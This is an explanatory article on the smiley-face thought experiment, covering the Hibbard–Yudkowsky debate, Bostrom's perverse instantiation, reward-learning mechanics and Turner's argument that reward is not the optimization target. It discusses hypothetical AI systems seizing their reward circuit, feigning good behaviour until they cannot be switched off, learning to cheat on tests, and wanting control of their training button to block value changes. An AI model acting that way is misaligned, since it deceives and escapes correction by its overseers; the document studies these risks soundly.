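# Would an AI trained on smiles want smiles? Reward as a training signal and the smiley-face scenario

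## What is the smiley-face scenario?

The smiley-face scenario is a thought experiment about artificial intelligence (AI). Engineers want a machine that makes people happy, but happiness is hard to measure, so they use human smiles to train it. The machine later becomes far more capable than its makers and produces smiles in ways nobody wanted, such as covering the galaxy with microscopic smiling faces or paralysing people's facial muscles into a permanent grin. Writers on AI risk have told versions of the story since the early 2000s, usually to show how a powerful system could do great harm without malice, by pursuing something close to what its makers had in mind.

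The story came out of a long quarrel between Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), which works on the dangers of advanced AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom took up the paralysed faces in a 2014 book. Hibbard and Yudkowsky argued mostly about whether a very intelligent machine could mistake a picture of a smile for a real one. Neither man pressed the question of whether a machine trained with smiles would pursue smiles at all. Separating these two questions requires a few terms from machine learning.

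### Reward, policy and goal

Imagine an assistant that talks with people and watches them through a camera. It receives a score of 1 whenever the person smiles and 0 otherwise. At first its remarks are more or less random. After each round of conversations, a training procedure adjusts the assistant to make the kinds of remark that preceded smiles more likely. Many thousands of rounds later, it tells decent jokes, asks after people's children and helps them fix their printers. This is reinforcement learning (RL), in which a system acts, receives a score, and is adjusted to make highly scored behaviour more likely. *Make Us Smile! AI and the Violation of Human Intentions* (Wolf-Brenner, 2021) illustrates the process with a mouse that runs maze after maze, with food and traps scattered at random, until it reliably picks the movements that bring the most food and the fewest traps.

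The score is the reward. The trained assistant is a policy, a rule that determines what the system does next from what it observes, such as a face or a complaint about a printer. The grader is whatever assigns the reward. It could be a person pressing a button, but here it is a program that checks whether the camera image shows a smile. If engineers made that program by training a network to predict how people would judge such images, the grader is a reward model, which stands in for human judges because they could never watch every conversation.

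The company that built the assistant wants contented customers and uses smiles only as a proxy for contentment. The two went together during training, but either can occur without the other. People also smile out of politeness or embarrassment, and plenty of contented people keep a straight face. As long as the assistant can only talk, this mismatch does little damage, because the practical way to make somebody smile is to please them.

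A goal is an outcome that a policy's choices favour across many situations, including ones that never came up in training. Testing whether smiles are the assistant's goal would require changing its circumstances, for example by giving it control of a printing press. If it starts printing photographs of smiling strangers and holding them up to the camera, that is evidence that its goal is smiles, or at least images the grader accepts as smiles. If it ignores the press and goes on telling jokes, that is evidence against smiles being its goal. Saying that an AI "wants" smiles means only that it has a goal in this sense, and implies nothing about feelings. Because any goal is a property of the policy rather than of the training process that assigns the reward, a person could know the reward rule exactly and still not know what the assistant wants.

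### From happy faces to molecular smileys

Hibbard was dissatisfied with laws for robots, such as the novelist Isaac Asimov's three laws of 1942. Laws are ambiguous and somebody has to judge how they apply, and Hibbard disliked the idea of "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) proposed giving machines emotions instead, by which he meant values that reinforce behaviour as food and pain do for an animal. The chief emotion would be unconditional love for all humans.

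In Hibbard's plan, engineers would first build fairly simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire the result into more complex machines as "innate emotional values", so that human happiness reinforces whatever the machine has been doing and unhappiness discourages it. In present-day terms, the recogniser is close to a reward model. Hibbard suggested that the machines could also learn to predict future human happiness, much as investors use learning programs to predict prices, and that these predictions could serve as values too. He recognised that a machine whose only value was average human happiness might have its behaviour reinforced when unhappy people died. He therefore took as his model a mother, who values each of her children and gives most of her energy to the one in need.

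The scenario's name is somewhat unfair to this proposal, since Hibbard wanted happiness and listed voices and body language as well as faces. Yudkowsky thought the longer list made no difference. In May 2003, on the SL4 mailing list, where the two men argued about advanced AI, he objected that a drug would satisfy Hibbard's definition of happiness, and that so would "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". He added that the design would seem to work as long as the AI lacked the physical means to replace people with mannequins or calculated that it would lose the fight.

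Hibbard (2003) quoted the objection and replied that it described a machine without intelligence, a tight loop from stimulus to response. An intelligent machine, he argued, would use a model of the world to predict the long-term effects of its actions. That model would connect human happiness with family life, food, shelter, freedom, friends and a meaningful vocation, and the machine would promote those. Hibbard used himself as an example. The sound of happiness in his wife's voice moves him, but his model of the world never leads him to drug her or replace her with a doll and a tape recording.

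That example deserved more attention than it got, because simple rewards helped shape humans, yet humans do not pursue those rewards in their most easily obtained form. But humans are a single case. Hibbard assumed that the same enrichment of simple values would happen in "any truly intelligent AI", which is the claim in dispute.

The following year, the example changed from mannequins to smiley faces. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) listed among the hard parts of building a safe AI the risk that an AI trained to make humans smile might acquire a goal that could be satisfied by tiling the solar system with tiny smiley faces. Two years later he circulated a draft chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a volume that Bostrom co-edited, in which he quoted Hibbard's 2001 proposal at length as an example of technical failure. He asked whether a network that had learned to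 recognise smiling people would also count a tiny picture of a smiley face, and whether hard-wiring that network into a superintelligence would end with the galaxy covered in such pictures.

Hibbard (2006) replied indignantly that by the time anyone can build a superintelligence, engineers will also be able to build a recogniser more accurate than any living human, and pictures of smiley faces will certainly not fool it. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) accuses Yudkowsky of contradicting himself by describing a machine that is intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley from a human face.

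Yudkowsky answered this natural objection in an email of 12 June 2006 and published his answer two years later in the essay *Magical Categories*. He agreed that the machine can tell a human smile from a smiley face. Telling two images apart only requires checking whether their pixels match. Deciding which of them counts as a "smile" is a different task, because no image carries a label that settles the matter.

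Suppose a machine is trained on three smiles, labelled positive, and some frowns, cats, a boat and a car, labelled negative. As the machine develops, it encounters new things: another human smile, more frowns and cats, some galaxies, some nanofactories and two molecular smiley faces. One way to classify the new items counts only the human smile as positive. Another also counts the molecular faces. Both fit every training example. The programmers prefer the first, but the training data doesn't contain that preference.

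Yudkowsky gave the example of black-and-white images 256 pixels on a side. Each has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2 to the power of 65,536 possible images. A concept here is any division of those images into positive and negative, so the number of concepts is 2 raised to the number of images. Each labelled example can at most halve the number of concepts that remain possible, so a learner with no bias would need a label for every possible image to identify one concept. Real learners need far fewer labels because they have an inductive bias, which makes them favour some concepts over others that fit the labelled examples equally well. How the machine classifies a molecular smiley depends on that bias, and more computing power does not by itself align the bias with what people want.

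Yudkowsky (2006) illustrated the danger with a story that he admitted might not be true. Army researchers trained a network to spot camouflaged tanks, using 50 photographs with tanks and 50 without. It then sorted another 100 photographs without a mistake. In the Pentagon's tests it did no better than chance, because the researchers had taken all the tank pictures on cloudy days and the network had learned to recognise the weather. Yudkowsky told Hibbard that a network the size of a planet would have failed in the same way if trained on the same examples.

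Hibbard (2006) rejected the comparison on 15 June, writing that reinforcement learning describes a problem that many algorithms might solve, including ones nobody has invented yet, so the failure of one crude network proves little. He argued that people constantly rely on agreeing about how to classify things, and that almost all of them agree a molecular smiley is not a human. A sufficiently intelligent machine would learn to classify as they do if agreement with humans reinforced its classifications. He had already revised his design along these lines in a 2004 paper, replacing the hard-wired recogniser with one that keeps learning. In the revised design, the agreement of the people it currently recognises reinforces the recogniser, while human happiness, as the recogniser judges it, reinforces the machine's outward behaviour.

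Yudkowsky saw the old problem one floor up. What counts as a human agreeing? Tiny speakers that chirp "Yes! Good job!" might do.

Yudkowsky was right that labels alone never determine how a learner will treat cases unlike any it has seen, whatever algorithm Hibbard might have used. But this argument shows only that the learner could misclassify such cases. How likely that is depends on the learner's inductive bias, which Yudkowsky's essay doesn't estimate, and Hibbard could reasonably expect a machine trained on many human judgements to share many of them.

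*Magical Categories* also argues that a perfectly accurate smile recogniser would not prevent disaster. Yudkowsky supposes that the machine's concept of a smile matches Hibbard's exactly, covering every facial expression Hibbard would call a smile and no others. The machine would behave well while it was weak, Yudkowsky wrote, because pleasing its programmers would be the only way it could get smiles. Once it was strong, it would take people's faces, wire them into permanent smiles and start making copies. These would be real smiles on human faces, correctly classified, and the disaster would come from the machine's pursuit of them.

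### Bostrom's frozen faces

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) considers a programmer who tries to control an AI by "endowing the AI with a final goal" that matches a human idea of a worthwhile outcome. A final goal is something the AI wants for its own sake. This can go wrong through what Bostrom calls perverse instantiation, in which the AI finds a way to satisfy its final goal that violates the intentions of the people who defined it. In his first example, the goal is "Make us smile" and the perverse instantiation is to "Paralyze human facial musculatures into constant beaming smiles".

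The philosopher John Danaher, writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, explains that a machine might paralyse people's faces into smiles rather than tell jokes, because jokes take effort and do not always work. People's habits of thought filter out paralysis before they consider it, but a machine may have no such filter. If the programmers amended the goal to "make us smile without directly interfering with our facial muscles", the AI would stimulate the part of the brain that controls those muscles. If they asked for happiness instead, it would put electrodes into the brain's pleasure centres.

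Bostrom accepts that such an intelligent machine may well know what its programmers meant. But its final goal is to make people smile or to make them happy, not to do what the programmers meant. Knowing their intentions would be useful to it only as a means to that goal, for instance by helping it pretend to behave well until nobody could switch it off.

Wolf-Brenner doubts the whole category of perverse instantiation. "Make us smile" doesn't specify what counts as a smile, whether the machine should maximize the number, length or intensity of smiles, or who "us" is, so a machine could meet the goal with smiling corpses. He blames the people who gave the vague order. When an order is clear, he argues, people often use AI because it can find methods they didn't intend. The makers of the Go program AlphaGo had not intended its celebrated 37th move in the second game of its winning match against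 the champion Lee Sedol, and nobody calls that move a perverse instantiation. This is a fair complaint about the definition, but it weakens the smiley-face example less, because AlphaGo's makers were delighted with move 37 once they saw it, and no programmer would be delighted with the paralysed faces.

Danaher reports a different criticism, which is more serious for the smiley-face scenario. The AI researcher Richard Loosemore argued that worries of this kind assume a particular style of AI system that nobody has to build.

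### Smiles as a goal and smiles as a signal

The assistant with the camera could be built in two ways. In one design, the running program estimates how many smiles each plan it considers will produce, then carries out the plan with the highest estimate. Smiles are its goal because a programmer wrote that goal into it. If the program learns enough anatomy, its plans will include paralyzing people's faces into smiles. That plan will score well, and the program will carry it out unless another plan scores higher. We can predict this from the design without a theory of the machine's motives.

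In the other design, described at the start, a smile detector outside the assistant sends a 1 or a 0 to a training procedure, which adjusts the assistant. After training, the engineers can unplug the detector and the assistant will go on talking to people as before. The design does not itself put an estimate of future smiles inside the assistant. Training may have produced one, or it may have given the assistant a large set of conversational habits that happen to please people, without making it aim for smiles in general.

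So the scenario has a goal reading, in which the agent's own machinery selects for smiles, and a signal reading, in which the training process scored smiles. Bostrom's example belongs to the goal reading throughout. Even when he turns to reward, he still has the programmer supply it as a final goal, which Danaher quotes as "Maximise the time-discounted integral of your future reward signal". The AI would then be maximising all the reward still to come, with later reward counting for less, and it might seize its own reward circuit and hold it at the maximum.

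Hibbard starts by treating reward as a training signal. In a December 2002 passage that Yudkowsky (2002) quoted back at him, he wrote that human safety lies in controlling the values that reinforce a machine's learning. But he shifts to treating reward as the machine's goal without saying so. In the 2001 article, he calls for machines that "want us to be happy and prosper" and then describes machines that are reinforced by human happiness, as though the two were the same. In 2006 he defended RL as a framework that separates an AI's motives from its means, which makes the reward a motive by definition.

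One of Hibbard's own examples counts against that definition. He wrote to Yudkowsky that evolution is a case of reinforcement learning in which survival and reproduction reinforce genetic mutations. He then quoted the AI researcher Eric Baum on the resulting creatures, which avoid pain, eat when hungry and desire their parents' approval. These goals are different from survival and reproduction, which provided the reinforcement.

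Yudkowsky uses both the training reading and the goal reading. In 2003 he wrote of mannequins that "satisfy" a definition, as if Hibbard's reinforcement values were a target that the machine already had. An email of 6 June 2006 combines the two readings. In it, Yudkowsky (2006) argued that a young AI cannot fill the galaxy with smiley faces, so it is never corrected for treating them as smiles, and that a grown one can no longer be corrected, because a vast number of molecular smileys outweigh its makers' frantic frowns. The missing correction is a point about training, but the grown machine would mass-produce smileys only if it already had them as a goal. *Magical Categories* describes connecting a trained classifier to an expected utility maximizer, a system that picks whichever action has the best predicted result. This is the goal reading with a learned component.

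Only the 2004 sentence explicitly describes training leading to a goal. It says that an AI "trained on" making humans smile "may acquire" a utility function, or goal, that smiley faces would satisfy. Yudkowsky rightly hedges the claim with "may", but he doesn't go on to argue for it. The item just above it in the same list concerns an AI that has a reward button as its fixed goal from the start, so he was aware of both kinds of case.

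Later retellings further blur the difference between a training signal and a goal. In Danaher's version, programmers "decide" on a final goal, and in *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, "you ask the AI to make people smile". Wolf-Brenner explicitly recasts the example as reinforcement learning, with an agent that is "only interested in maximizing goal achievement, thus reward gain", and connects the signal to the goal only with the word "thus".

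Hibbard's design partly supports the reading that the machine would have a favourable response from the recogniser as its goal. The recogniser stays inside the finished machine, which also predicts future happiness. If the machine also chooses its actions by predicting how the recogniser will respond to each one, then a favourable response is its goal by construction. People go wrong when they apply the same story to systems whose reward stays outside them, such as the assistant with the camera.

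For those systems, Yudkowsky's argument about categories also applies to goals. During training, nearly every smile the assistant received came with a pleased person, a good conversation and a score of 1. A policy that aimed at any one of these would have earned about as much reward as a policy that aimed at smiles, and so would a policy with good habits and no aim beyond the next remark. Rewards therefore do not determine which goal a machine learns, or whether it learns one, just as labels do not determine which category it learns. Yudkowsky used the point about labels to show that the machine might learn the wrong idea of a smile. The same reasoning shows that it might not pursue smiles at all. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, later based an objection to the scenario on this difference between reward and goal.

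Showing that the training signal becomes the AI's goal therefore requires an argument about what training does to the AI, and everything alarming in the smiley-face scenario depends on that argument. Under what conditions, if any, does an AI rewarded for smiles during training come to want smiles, or the reward itself?

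## What does a reward do to the AI being trained?

Policy-gradient methods, the usual way of applying RL to language models, use each reward to make a small change to the policy's parameters, the numbers that determine how the policy behaves. A large language model has billions of parameters.

A round of training goes as follows. The policy gives each possible action a probability, and the procedure draws one action at random according to those probabilities. The grader scores the result. The procedure then subtracts a baseline, often an average of recent rewards, to find out whether the action did better or worse than usual. If it did better, the procedure shifts the parameters in the direction that makes the action more probable in that situation, and if it did worse, in the opposite direction. REINFORCE, the simplest of these methods, does all this in one line:

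new θ = θ + α × (R − b) × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here θ stands for the parameters, s for the situation the policy observes, and a for the action drawn. The policy takes that action in that situation with probability π(a | s). R is the reward, b is the baseline, and the step size α is a positive number that the engineers choose. The gradient, ∇ log π(a | s), is a list with one entry per parameter, which measures how fast the logarithm of the action's probability would rise if that parameter rose slightly. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists this estimator among the most common, with R − b replaced by the action's "advantage", meaning how much better the action is than average.

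### A joke earns a smile

Suppose the smile-trained assistant has arms and can tell a joke, tidy the room or stay silent when somebody comes home from work. Its parameters are three numbers, one preference for each action. The softmax formula turns these preferences into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each one and dividing each result by the sum of the results. When all three preferences are zero, each action has a probability of 1/3. Suppose the baseline is also 1/3 and the step size is 1, which is larger than engineers would normally use but keeps the arithmetic short.

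For softmax preferences, the gradient's entry for the action drawn is 1 minus that action's probability, and its entry for each other action is the negative of that other action's probability. Suppose the assistant tells a joke and the person smiles, so R − b is 2/3. The joke's preference goes up by 2/3 × 2/3, or 0.444, and the other two each go down by 2/3 × 1/3, or 0.222. The joke's probability rises from 33% to about 49%, and tidying and silence fall to about 25% each.

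If the assistant had stayed silent and got no smile, R − b would have been −1/3. The probability of silence would have dropped to about 26%, and the probabilities of the joke and the tidying would have risen to about 37% each, even though the assistant had not yet tried either.

The baseline makes reward work differently from a wage, because only the difference between the reward and the baseline, R − b, affects training. Once the assistant wins a smile nearly every time, the average reward is close to 1, R − b is close to zero, and another smile changes almost nothing. If it wins a smile every time, R − b is exactly zero and it learns nothing from the rewards. When the baseline is an average, adding the same amount to every reward also makes no difference. If the detector sent 1,001 for a smile and 1,000 for a straight face, instead of 1 and 0, the average would rise by 1,000 too and training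 would go on as before.

The methods that engineers use on language models keep this core. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman et al., 2017) introduced proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO makes several updates from one batch of experience, so it must keep the policy from changing too much at once. It divides an action's new probability by its old one and removes any benefit from pushing that ratio outside a narrow band around 1. With a band of 20% either way, a common choice, there would be a benefit to raising the joke's probability to 40% in the example, but no further benefit to raising it to 49%. PPO usually also trains a value function, which predicts future reward and helps estimate the advantage, as *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) explains.

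Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) doesn't use a value function. It samples several replies to the same prompt and calculates each reply's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the reply's reward, then dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose a smile earns a reward of 1 and no smile earns 0. If three of eight replies to a complaint about a printer get smiles, the average is 0.375, so those three have an advantage of about +1.29 and the other five about −0.77. If all eight get smiles, every advantage is zero.

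A language model's reply can be hundreds of words long, and a single reward for the whole reply raises or lowers the probability of all of them. If a reply contains a good joke and a pointless remark about the weather, a smile reinforces both. The remark stops becoming more likely only because other replies include it and don't earn a smile, or leave it out and earn smiles just as often.

### Actions the policy never tries

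The assistant could also take a fourth action, which is to take hold of the person's face and push the corners of the mouth up. The detector classifies the result as a smile, so this action would earn a 1 every time. But if the assistant starts with a one-in-a-million chance of doing this in each round, the chance that it happens even once in 10,000 rounds is about 1%. In the other 99% of cases, nothing reinforces the action, because the detector scores only what the assistant has done.

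Each update changes every preference, so the preference for forcing faces moves a little even when the assistant does something else. But this change is proportional to the probability of forcing faces, so here it is less than a millionth per update. Even a first forced smile, with the baseline still at 1/3, would only raise that probability from one in a million to about 2.4 in a million.

Geodesic, a research group that studies how a model's state before RL affects what it learns from RL, has simulated competition between actions in small softmax policies. On average, an action's preference changes at a rate equal to its advantage multiplied by its probability, so if two actions are equally rewarded, the one that starts out more likely increases its lead. When Geodesic gave two such actions equal starting probabilities and trained on small samples, chance early in training determined which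 one came to dominate. The joke has a similar lead over tidying after its first smile, even if people would have smiled as readily at a tidy room.

In another of Geodesic's simulations, honest attempts at a task earned 0.8 on average, because the AI could solve only 80% of the tasks, while cheating always earned 1. Policies that rarely cheated at the start learned honest work first, but enough further training could make them cheat. With exact updates instead of random samples, this model always ends up at the action with the highest reward. So if jokes earned a smile four times in five and forcing faces earned one every time, a one-in-a-million starting probability of forcing faces would delay the switch by a few million rounds at the step size used above, but would not prevent it. A low starting probability protects people only as long as the assistant never tries the action, which is hard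 to guarantee over a long training run.

Some actions are impossible during training, though. An assistant without arms cannot force anyone's face into a smile, and no AI can cover the galaxy with molecular smileys during a training run. Reward cannot reinforce such acts directly. If a trained system ever did one of them, training would have to have strengthened something else that carried over to the new circumstances.

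Reinforcing one action can also affect others, which a table of separate preferences leaves out. In a neural network, different actions depend on many of the same parameters, so reinforcing one can make similar ones more likely, even if the policy has never tried them. For example, an assistant rewarded for making people smile by tickling them might become more likely to touch their faces. The update formula alone does not determine how far this effect spreads, because that also depends on the network and what it had already learned.

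### What the policy can observe

In the REINFORCE formula, the reward R multiplies the change to the parameters of the policy π after the policy has acted. The method does not require the policy to receive R as an input.

A fully trained version of the three-action assistant might consist of the preferences 4, 0 and 0. It would tell a joke about 96% of the time and, if people like jokes, get nearly all the available smiles. But none of these numbers is a count or a forecast of smiles. Adding 1,000 to each would leave the assistant's behaviour the same, which could hardly be true if they were estimates of reward. Turner's objection to the scenario starts from this fact.

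The three numbers prove only that a policy can score well without representing reward. A larger network might represent it anyway, and we couldn't tell from its score, just as we can't tell from the score which goal the policy has. Geodesic illustrated this with a simulated policy that mixed three patterns of thought. One usually failed at the task. The other two succeeded equally often in training, but in new situations one kept succeeding and the other mostly failed. Training increased the shares of both successful patterns and favoured whichever started with the larger share. Runs with different starting shares looked identical in training but behaved differently in new situations. Geodesic offers these simulations as aids to intuition, not as proof that language models behave this way.

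Some agents do observe their reward. A program that learns a video game from the screen may see the running score. The assistant with the camera is an intermediate case. It isn't shown the 1 or the 0, but it sees the face from which the detector computes them. In a long conversation, it can use the smile that followed its last remark to choose the next one. A policy that changes the subject when a joke falls flat will get more reward than one that continues with it. Training will therefore tend to produce a policy that registers smiles, which is only a step towards one that pursues them.

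PPO's value function is a different kind of partial exception, because it is trained only to predict reward. Engineers can discard it after training, but in some designs it shares layers with the policy, so the policy's own network contains features that help predict reward.

Language models can also read about their reward. A model writing software may find the tests that will grade its program in its working folder, and a prompt may state what a good answer must contain. Pretraining text also includes plenty about graders and what they like. Pretraining is the stage before RL in which the model learns to predict large amounts of writing. With this information, a model can sometimes work out what will score well before it acts. If it chooses its reply this way and the reply scores well, the update strengthens that way of choosing along with the rest of the reply. Agents that plan by predicting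 reward are even less like the three-number assistant.

### Machines trained on human reactions

Researchers have built systems that learn from people's faces, and these systems differ a good deal in what they could observe. The early ones needed help to detect even a smile. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes an experiment by Joost Broekens in which a robot learned faster when a person's expressions served as extra reinforcement. The person wore nine stickers on their face to help the software read the expressions.

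*How to Shape the Humor of a Robot* (Weber, Ritschel and colleagues, 2018) describes the system most similar to the joke-telling assistant, a small robot with a movable face. The robot had 108 jokes, 19 grimaces and 23 sounds, grouped into categories that it could combine. It used a webcam and a microphone to estimate the probability that the listener was smiling and the probability that they were laughing. The reward was the average of these two estimates from the punchline to the end of the performance. The robot's only information about the situation was the same two estimates, measured when it was about to choose.

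This robot learned by estimating rewards rather than by using a policy gradient. Its program tried every category once, then chose the one with the highest estimated reward nine times out of ten. Estimates of future smiles and laughter therefore guided the robot's choices as it ran, much as in the goal reading of the smiley-face scenario. But the robot could choose only harmless actions, such as a grimace, so the experiment could not show what such a system does when it can get smiles without amusing anyone.

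Twenty-four students each had one session with the learning robot and one with a robot that chose at random. Weber and colleagues report no difference in amusement between the robots across both sessions. When they compared only the first sessions, with 12 people in each group, the learning robot got significantly more smiles and laughter. They chose that comparison after seeing that impressions from the first session had carried over into the second, so the result deserves some caution. Listeners also sometimes rated the random robot as funnier, which the team attributes to its greater variety. A policy can evidently score higher on the smile detector without a matching improvement in people's ratings.

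In *Face valuing* (2016), Veeriah, Pilarski and Sutton went further and let the agent see the user's face. Their agent learned to estimate the user's satisfaction from facial expressions, and needed far fewer explicit rewards from the user than a conventional agent did. According to *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), the agent's policy depended only on the user's expression, not on the state of the task.

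Other researchers replaced the live human with a model. In *Visceral Machines*, McDuff and Kapoor (2019) built a reward from a model of people's pulse, which reflects the body's reaction to driving too fast round a bend. With a colleague, they then built a similar reward from spontaneous smiles. As Cui and colleagues describe it, this second system models the probability that a human demonstrator would smile and biases the agent towards behaviour that raises the prediction. Because the smiles were only predicted, the agent had no live face to please or tamper with. The smile reward was meant to encourage exploration, and with it the agent's runs lasted longer, covered more ground and had fewer collisions. The data it gathered also sped up learning on several vision tasks.

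Cui and colleagues used people's faces as evidence of what they wanted. They had 17 people watch a simulated taxi drive around a grid. The taxi earned 6 points for picking up a passenger and lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and 5 for hitting a parked car. The viewers' pay depended on the taxi's score, and nobody told them that their faces would be used to teach anything. The team then trained a network on recordings of the viewers to guess, from their facial movements and head motion, which of the three events had just happened.

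The researchers then tested the network live on ten new people. The taxi started with no information about which kind of object had which value. It kept a probability for every possible assignment of the three values, updated these probabilities as the viewer reacted, and followed a nearly optimal plan for the most likely assignment. It did better than a random policy in nine of the ten sessions, and in seven it ended up giving the highest probability to an assignment that led to the best driving. The trial was small and informal, and the viewers were friends of the researchers who took part unpaid from home during the pandemic.

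The taxi could observe only the map, and the viewer's face influenced it only by changing its estimate of what each object was worth. Forcing a viewer to grin might have corrupted that estimate, but grins earned no points in the taxi's plans. A system can learn from faces without receiving smiles as reward or choosing actions to produce them.

The recordings also suggest that smiles are a poor training signal. Smiles made up a large share of the viewers' reactions, but they did not closely match good or bad events. Frowns and nods were better indicators. Cui and colleagues note that this contradicts several earlier studies that treated every smile as approval, and that people also smile from frustration. In that setting, a taxi rewarded only for smiles would have received little useful information about driving.

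Later work has used other signals. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) describes a simulated robot arm that learned to pick up objects and avoid obstacles using rewards decoded from human brain activity. It did about as well as an arm trained with a detailed hand-written reward.

For language models, the nearest thing to training on smiles uses simulated people. In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to comfort a user played by a larger one, DeepSeek-V3. The simulated user updated an emotion score between 0 and 100 after each reply, and the final score, divided by 100, was the reward for the whole conversation. Training with PPO, and with instructions to think before each reply, raised the model's score on a test of emotional support from 13.3 to 79.2. GRPO raised it to 72.0. On everyday chat, which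 the model had not trained on, the PPO version's score rose from 37.8 to 62.1. DeepSeek-V3 normally played the user in the tests too, so the gains are better evidence that the model learned to please this simulated user than that it would comfort a person.

The policy in this experiment saw the conversation so far, including the user's replies, while the emotion score went to the training procedure. But its prompt also instructed it to improve its friend's mood or bring the two of them closer. If the trained model aims to cheer people up, its high score doesn't show whether that aim came from the reward, the instruction or what the model had learned beforehand.

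## Why might an AI trained on smiles want neither smiles nor reward?

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that RL agents generally do not try to maximize their reward. Turner says he believed they did even after a doctorate in RL theory. He defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. Such an agent would rather receive the reward for eating pizza than eat the pizza. Because the definition concerns only the agent's choices, an agent can meet it without explicitly representing reward.

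Suppose the smile-trained assistant must choose between two rooms. One has a person who enjoys jokes, but the engineers have unplugged the smile detector, so the person's smile will produce no reward. The other is empty except for a switch that sends a 1 to the training procedure. An assistant that optimizes for reward reliably picks the empty room. An assistant that wants smiles picks the room with the person, and one that only has a habit of joking with people probably does too. Wanting smiles and wanting reward are therefore different results of training, and Turner argues mainly against the claim that training produces an AI that wants reward.

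### The argument step by step

Turner's essay wanders a good deal, but its main argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Reward acts on a policy only by strengthening the computations that led to it. A computation here is anything the network does between observing and acting, such as recognising a bored face and picking a joke.
2. Early in training, those computations concern people, jokes and tasks, not reward.
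3. Once strengthened, they keep steering the agent towards whatever they are about.
4. So the trained agent will not primarily value reward.

Reward works by strengthening whatever led to it, which is almost a restatement of the update formula. Turner illustrates this with a person who goes out for pizza with friends. The first bite releases reward in the brain, and a process called credit assignment picks out the thoughts and decisions responsible, such as noticing that the pizza shop is nearby or raising the slice to the mouth. These become more likely in similar situations. Thoughts about reward, such as how rewarding the pizza would be, also become more likely if the person was having them, but the process doesn't create them automatically.

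In November 2022 Turner corrected the essay, which had said that reward reinforces the computations that came before it. He now says that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain situations, and that it can create new lines of thought as well as strengthen old ones. This weakens the argument, because a policy that starts with no thoughts about reward could still develop them. Turner suspects that training extends existing patterns of thought more easily than it creates new ones. For example, someone who already runs from wolves and is then frightened by a bear can learn to run from large furry animals in general. That seems plausible, but it is only a reason to expect reward-directed thinking to develop late.

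Turner argues that an AI's early computations are not about reward. In Turner's example, a person trains an AI by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a trash can. The AI's network is processing information about trash and arm movements at the time, so each press strengthens its routines for handling trash. Someone might object that the AI could instead start out thinking that putting trash away will lead to reward. Turner replies that if the AI works in a blue room, it could equally start out thinking that putting trash away will lead to the wall being blue, and asks why anyone would consider either possibility.

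This comparison is weak because the wall stays blue whatever the AI does, so attending to it never helps the AI choose an action. Reward depends on what the AI does, and so does anything visible that accompanies reward, such as the trainer's hand moving towards the button. Turner's reply works best for an agent that starts out ignorant and cannot observe such signs, and he has since withdrawn it for language models, which have read about reward before RL begins. He also considers an AI that bumps the button by accident early in training, which would make it more likely to press the button again. He advises keeping the button away from the AI until it understands what pressing it does. This is sensible, but it means the conclusion depends on how carefully the engineers arrange the training.

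Suppose the AI later works out that the button changes its network. Pressing it would make the AI more inclined to press it again, and eventually the AI would stop putting trash away. Turner argues that the AI would decide against pressing the button because its decisions come from routines concerned with trash. He thinks most people avoid wireheading, or stimulating their own reward system directly, for the same reason. They care about things such as their dogs, and wireheading would make them stop caring about those things.

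This works only if the AI already has something like a goal, understands its own training and can foresee how pressing the button would change it. Many policies meet none of these conditions. Even an AI that is indifferent to reward might not leave the button alone. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the essay, says in a footnote to it that the AI would probably want control of the button, to prevent changes to its values that it wouldn't endorse.

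In another footnote, Turner guesses that most people, offered either pizza without the pleasure of eating it or the pleasure without the pizza, would take the pleasure unless they were really hungry. He defines a reward optimizer by the same choice, with reward in place of pleasure. He could reply that pleasure may not be the brain's reward signal, since he says he doesn't know how the two are related, or that people choose differently when their dogs are at stake. Still, humans are his main example of agents that did not come to pursue their reward, and they support his argument less clearly than the rest of the essay suggests. His conclusion allows for this with the word "primarily", since he expects intelligent RL agents to have some desire for reward, but a weaker one than their desires for other things.

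### Doesn't training select for reward?

Turner argues that training doesn't necessarily produce agents that pursue reward just because it strengthens whatever earns reward. Evolution selected for genetic fitness, or success in passing on genes, but it produced creatures that pursue other things, as in Hibbard's example.

He adds that different goals can lead to the same rewards. If an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches the only red object around, training favours aiming at red things as strongly as aiming at reward.

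This holds only while the reward exactly matches the task. A smile detector also outputs a 1 for an embarrassed smile, and perhaps for a photograph of a smile. An assistant that aims to please people will sometimes get less reward than one that aims at the detector's output, and training will favour the second approach if the assistant ever tries it. Critics of Turner base much of their case on such mismatches.

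Some theorems guarantee that RL ends with a policy that gets as much reward as possible. Turner discusses value iteration, a method that keeps a table with an estimate of future reward for every situation and repeatedly passes high estimates back to the situations that lead there. If taking cocaine on the other side of the world brought an enormous reward, the high estimate would eventually spread back to the agent's present location, and the agent would set off. Turner objects that real agents don't explore so thoroughly, since one that tried every action at least once would quickly kill itself. He concludes that the theorems don't apply to such agents "even in spirit". That goes too far, because an agent can find one particular way of getting more reward without trying everything. In Geodesic's simulations, policies that rarely cheated at first could still end up cheating after enough training.

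### Is reward the goal by definition?

In December 2025, Turner separated three claims that his essay combines: that reward is not by definition what a trained agent pursues, that reward functions do not represent goals in realistic settings, and that RL will not in practice produce systems that primarily optimize the reward signal. A reader could easily accept the first claim, which is about definitions, and reject the third, which is a forecast.

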